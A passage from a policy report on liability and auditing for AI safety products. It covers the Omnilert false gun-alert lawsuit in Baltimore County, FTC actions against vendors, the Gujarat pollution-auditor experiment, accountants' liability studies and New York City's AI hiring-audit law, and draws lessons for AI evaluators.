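| 7:05 to 7:06 | School safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that officers drew their guns, ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

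Maryland's inspector general for education investigated within weeks and concluded that the boy's hand movements, rather than the bag alone, had set off the alert. The inspector general found no bias in the software, though Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general also found a problem with how the alerts reached people. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the image, which could have hidden the text message announcing the cancellation. Investigators couldn't confirm that the schools had trained their staff, because they received no attendance records.

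The students' lawsuit cites the report for its claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives more exact figures. Omnilert's monitoring dismissed 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, it would have forwarded about 400, and fewer than four of those would have needed the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts were for replica weapons or objects worth checking, so not all of them were errors.

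The suit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. Most of the other alerts may have had lower scores. But if fewer than 1 in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police, a principal who takes "90%" to mean a nine-in-ten chance of danger will probably be badly misled.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. They accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of unlawful searches, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such software without proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. The order would bind the county and its schools but not Omnilert, which fits the evidence that the schools' own procedures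 turned a cancelled alert into an armed response.

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by spotting a possible threat and sending it for human review. Its best argument is that the reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes and the principal then acted on it anyway. In American negligence law, someone else's later mistake normally excuses the first party only if it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. The students can reply that a vendor sending alarming pictures to many people's phones should foresee that someone will miss a cancellation. Michele Gilman, a law professor interviewed in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), thinks the later errors "don't necessarily erase" Omnilert's negligence. The court has not yet ruled.

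### Penalties for claims, not for failures

| System | What the vendor promised or disclaimed | Who faced action | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid's facial recognition | First vendor disclaimed accuracy | Rite Aid, by the FTC | Five-year ban on Rite Aid's use; no action against the vendors |
| Evolv's scanners | Promised to detect all weapons | Evolv, by the FTC | Limits on advertising; some schools may cancel |
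| Omnilert in Nashville | Promised detection before a shot | Omnilert and its installer, by a student | Undecided |
| Omnilert in Baltimore County | Maintains that it flags possible threats for people to review | Omnilert, the county, its school board and officials, by four students | Undecided |

In these cases, no regulator penalised a vendor because its product failed. The FTC acted against Evolv and Workado over what they had claimed, and Maryland's inspector general addressed its recommendations to the schools. The UK's fine on Advanced, the health software supplier, was different because data protection law gave Advanced its own duty to keep records secure, while gun detector vendors have no similar duty to ensure their products find guns.

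The FTC could in theory call it unfair to sell a safety product that the vendor knows doesn't work, even if the vendor made no false claim. But the vendor would reply that the buyer could have tested the product or read the disclaimer, and the Rytr decision suggests that the present commission would be reluctant to bring such a case.

A vendor can therefore reduce its risk from regulators by promising less, without making its product any better. A company that falsely advertises near-perfect detection can't rely on a disclaimer deep in its contract. But SafePrompt's terms, which disclaim responsibility for attacks that get past its filter, would be hard to challenge as deceptive if its advertising was equally frank. Schools and clinics are unlikely to pay much for a safety product whose seller promises nothing. This pushes vendors to make claims, and claims of that kind gave the FTC its case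 against Evolv.

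## Whether liability or independence makes auditors more accurate

A school that doubts a scanner vendor's advertising can ask an outside evaluator to check it, but that helps only if the evaluator's report is accurate. Supporters of gatekeeper liability expect evaluators to be accurate if they must pay for their mistakes. Supporters of licensing rely more on supervision and on independence from the client. Most of the useful evidence comes from pollution inspection and accounting, where researchers can compare an auditor's report with a second measurement or with later events.

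### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for some factories.

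Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report under the old system could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 as they were. The reform had four parts:

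- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

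Late in the second year the colleges also took readings at some of the ordinary plants, which gave the researchers a comparison.

| | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

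At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93% of dust readings met the limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors of reformed plants still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked for a plant in the reformed system. Better auditors joining that system therefore can't explain the result.

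The plants also cut pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at ordinary ones, a moderate difference relative to how widely readings vary. Most of the difference came from water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty ordinary plants account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

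Nearly all of the reduction in pollution from accurate audits came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

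### What the experiment leaves open

The reform changed four things at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues found signs that paying auditors for accuracy mattered, because the pollution auditors reported at reformed plants jumped when that pay began. But this evidence compares two years rather than randomly chosen groups.

They also argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a good report, and auditors known for leniency would still win clients if assignment weren't random.

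The experiment didn't test liability, because no auditor in either group faced a new claim for damages. It shows that auditors can become much more accurate without the threat of lawsuits, but not whether lawsuits would have worked as well or improved accuracy further.

Gujarat's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant even though they had to be certified. The regulator recertified each team every two years, required its members to have relevant degrees, and limited it to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and mostly reviewed them as a formality. A licensing authority for AI evaluators could make the same mistake if it checked qualifications but never repeated a test.

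Some evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from a very different market, credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That fits the Gujarat result, though Strobl and Xia could not assign agencies at random.

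### What happens when auditors' liability changes

Researchers can't easily run an experiment in which some auditors are liable for their mistakes and others aren't, so they compare periods or places with different laws. Differences other than the law may therefore explain the results.

One study supports the gatekeeper view. In 1995 the United States made it harder for shareholders to sue auditors and others over securities fraud. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) looked at companies that later went bankrupt and found that, after the change, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might not survive. This suggests that auditors grow less cautious when the risk of a lawsuit falls. But because the study covered only bankrupt companies, it can't show whether auditors had previously issued too many warnings about companies that survived.

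Lennox and Li (2012) found no evidence that audit quality fell after large UK audit firms became limited liability partnerships in the early 2000s. This change protected partners' personal assets if a colleague's negligent audit led to a claim. The firms themselves remained liable, however, so the study tested a smaller change than abolishing liability.

A study of American state law is evidence against the gatekeeper view. Under the "audit interference rule", a negligent auditor can't usually reduce the damages it owes a client by showing that the client was careless too, unless that carelessness interfered with the audit. Some states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which moved legal risk from auditors to their clients. In Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found that clients in those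 states then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to issue restatements, which correct accounts already published.

Park and colleagues explain their result by arguing that clients with more to lose demand better audits. Supporters of deployer responsibility similarly argue that a liable clinic will pay for a better filter. But the rule concerns claims by the client, so the study doesn't show what would happen if injured strangers could sue. Fewer restatements could also mean that more errors went unnoticed.

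The number of lawsuits against auditors is also weak evidence of how accurate they are. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) found in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* that shareholders had brought fewer suits against American auditors each year since the 1995 law, and that courts had dismissed more of them. Better audits alone could not explain the decline, so the researchers also considered whether Supreme Court rulings had made suing harder. Having few lawsuits against AI evaluators would be equally weak evidence that their tests were good.

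#### Germany after Wirecard

Germany's reform after the Wirecard scandal looks like a promising test of whether liability makes auditors more accurate, because it raised their liability on a single date, 1 July 2021. Before then, according to Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021), the law capped an auditor's liability at €1 million per audit, or €4 million for listed companies. Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity* gives the new limit for listed companies as €16 million. Liability for grossly negligent audits of listed companies is now unlimited.

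The same law also tightened the rules on independence. It removed the options that had let companies keep the same audit firm for up to 20 or 24 years, according to Neumeister (2026), a German dissertation on joint audits. Listed companies, banks and insurers must now generally change firms after ten years. The law also banned auditors from selling these clients tax and valuation services that had previously been allowed, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years instead of seven. A simple comparison of German audits before and after 2021 therefore can't show whether liability or independence caused any improvement.

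The new cap is also small compared with the largest failures. The old cap was about 0.2% of the €1.9 billion in cash missing from Wirecard, and the new one is about 0.8%.

These studies support liability less strongly than the Gujarat experiment supports independence combined with repeat checks, partly because liability is harder to study. Accountants in all these countries were liable to someone throughout, so the research compares degrees of liability. Many AI evaluators may owe injured people no duty at all, and nobody knows whether the first real threat of a lawsuit would change their work more than a higher liability cap changes an accountant's.

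### What New York City's bias audits show

New York City's hiring law is the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI auditors. It requires auditors to be independent but doesn't license them or make them liable to job applicants. Most of the evidence so far is about whether employers publish audits, with much less on whether the audits are accurate.

Early on, few employers published the documents the law required. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for them at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

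A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke New York City's AI hiring law, because the employer may not use an AI hiring tool or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. The city's rules make it easy to decide that a tool isn't covered. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that weighs a candidate's AI score equally with an interview can argue that it needs no audit.

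Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. By the usual rule of thumb, a ratio below that suggests possible discrimination. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just within the limit was a sign of invented data. New York's results may have a more innocent explanation, since employers whose tools scored badly could have stopped using them, or decided that the law didn't apply and published nothing. Someone would have to repeat the calculations with the original data to find out.

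#### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, came closest to doing this in December 2025. The office examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies published the results.

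The Comptroller's staff reviewed documents and did not rerun the hiring software, so the 17 don't prove that an auditor's figures were wrong. They may also understate the problem, because all 32 companies had already chosen to publish something. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that a regulator can read audit reports and miss most of what a closer reader would question. The department had an enforcement workbook and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither for these reviews.

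When the Comptroller tested the complaints system, three-quarters of the test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

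New York City also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could show whether the tools do harm, but not necessarily whether the audits were accurate.

#### What auditors disagree about

Even a careful auditor has to make choices that the law leaves open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules prescribe a few calculations but don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

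Auditors have filled the gaps differently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its writers' work as auditors, adds checks on the company's governance and risk assessment to the required comparison between groups. Another auditor could do only the comparison and still comply. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for these audits, lists the reliability of the data among the problems they met.

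Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the same law. Auditors said they had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but the accounts are consistent with what the Comptroller found later.

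The required calculation can mislead even when the auditor does it correctly. For tools that give each candidate a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if men hold the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Neither a lawsuit for careless arithmetic nor a stricter test of independence would have helped the women, because the auditor made no mistake. Filippi and colleagues work for a company that sells AI audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

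### What carries over to AI evaluators

The Gujarat method should work for AI tests that a second evaluator can repeat. A regulator could have someone recalculate a fifth of New York's impact ratios from the same records. If the clinic's evaluator reports how a chatbot answered 5,000 dosing questions, a second firm could send the same questions to the same version and compare the results. The clinic would have to keep a copy of that version, because the filter's vendor might update it before the second test.

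Repeat checks could also make careful work more profitable than careless work without very large penalties. In the earlier example, a careless test saved the evaluator €50,000. If a regulator repeated one test in five and always recognised careless work, any penalty above €250,000 would outweigh the expected saving. If each repeat cost €60,000, the checks would add an average of €12,000 to the cost of every test.

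Illinois's law and the federal proposals include little of this. The developer would still choose its auditor and could drop a strict one the following year.

Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for the most advanced models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and all of them measured the same pollutants with the same methods. Few firms can test a frontier model thoroughly, and some of those may also work for its developer or for a rival. A new evaluator needs time to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year where it takes a lot of work to learn about each client, but this would also give the client more time to build a friendly relationship with its evaluator.

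The lack of agreed standards makes it hard to pay auditors for accuracy, just as it makes it hard to award damages for negligence. The engineering colleges could tell an auditor's error from an honest reading because the legal limit and the method of measurement were fixed. If two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair, cutting one's pay for departing from the other's answer would punish disagreement. Tests with a clear right answer, such as whether a filter blocks a known lethal dose, are better places to start with either approach.

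Repeat tests would also help injured people if regulators published the results or let courts see them. The clinic's patients would struggle to prove that an evaluator had been careless using only its report. They would have much stronger evidence if a second test of the same version found 40 dangerous answers where the first had reported four.
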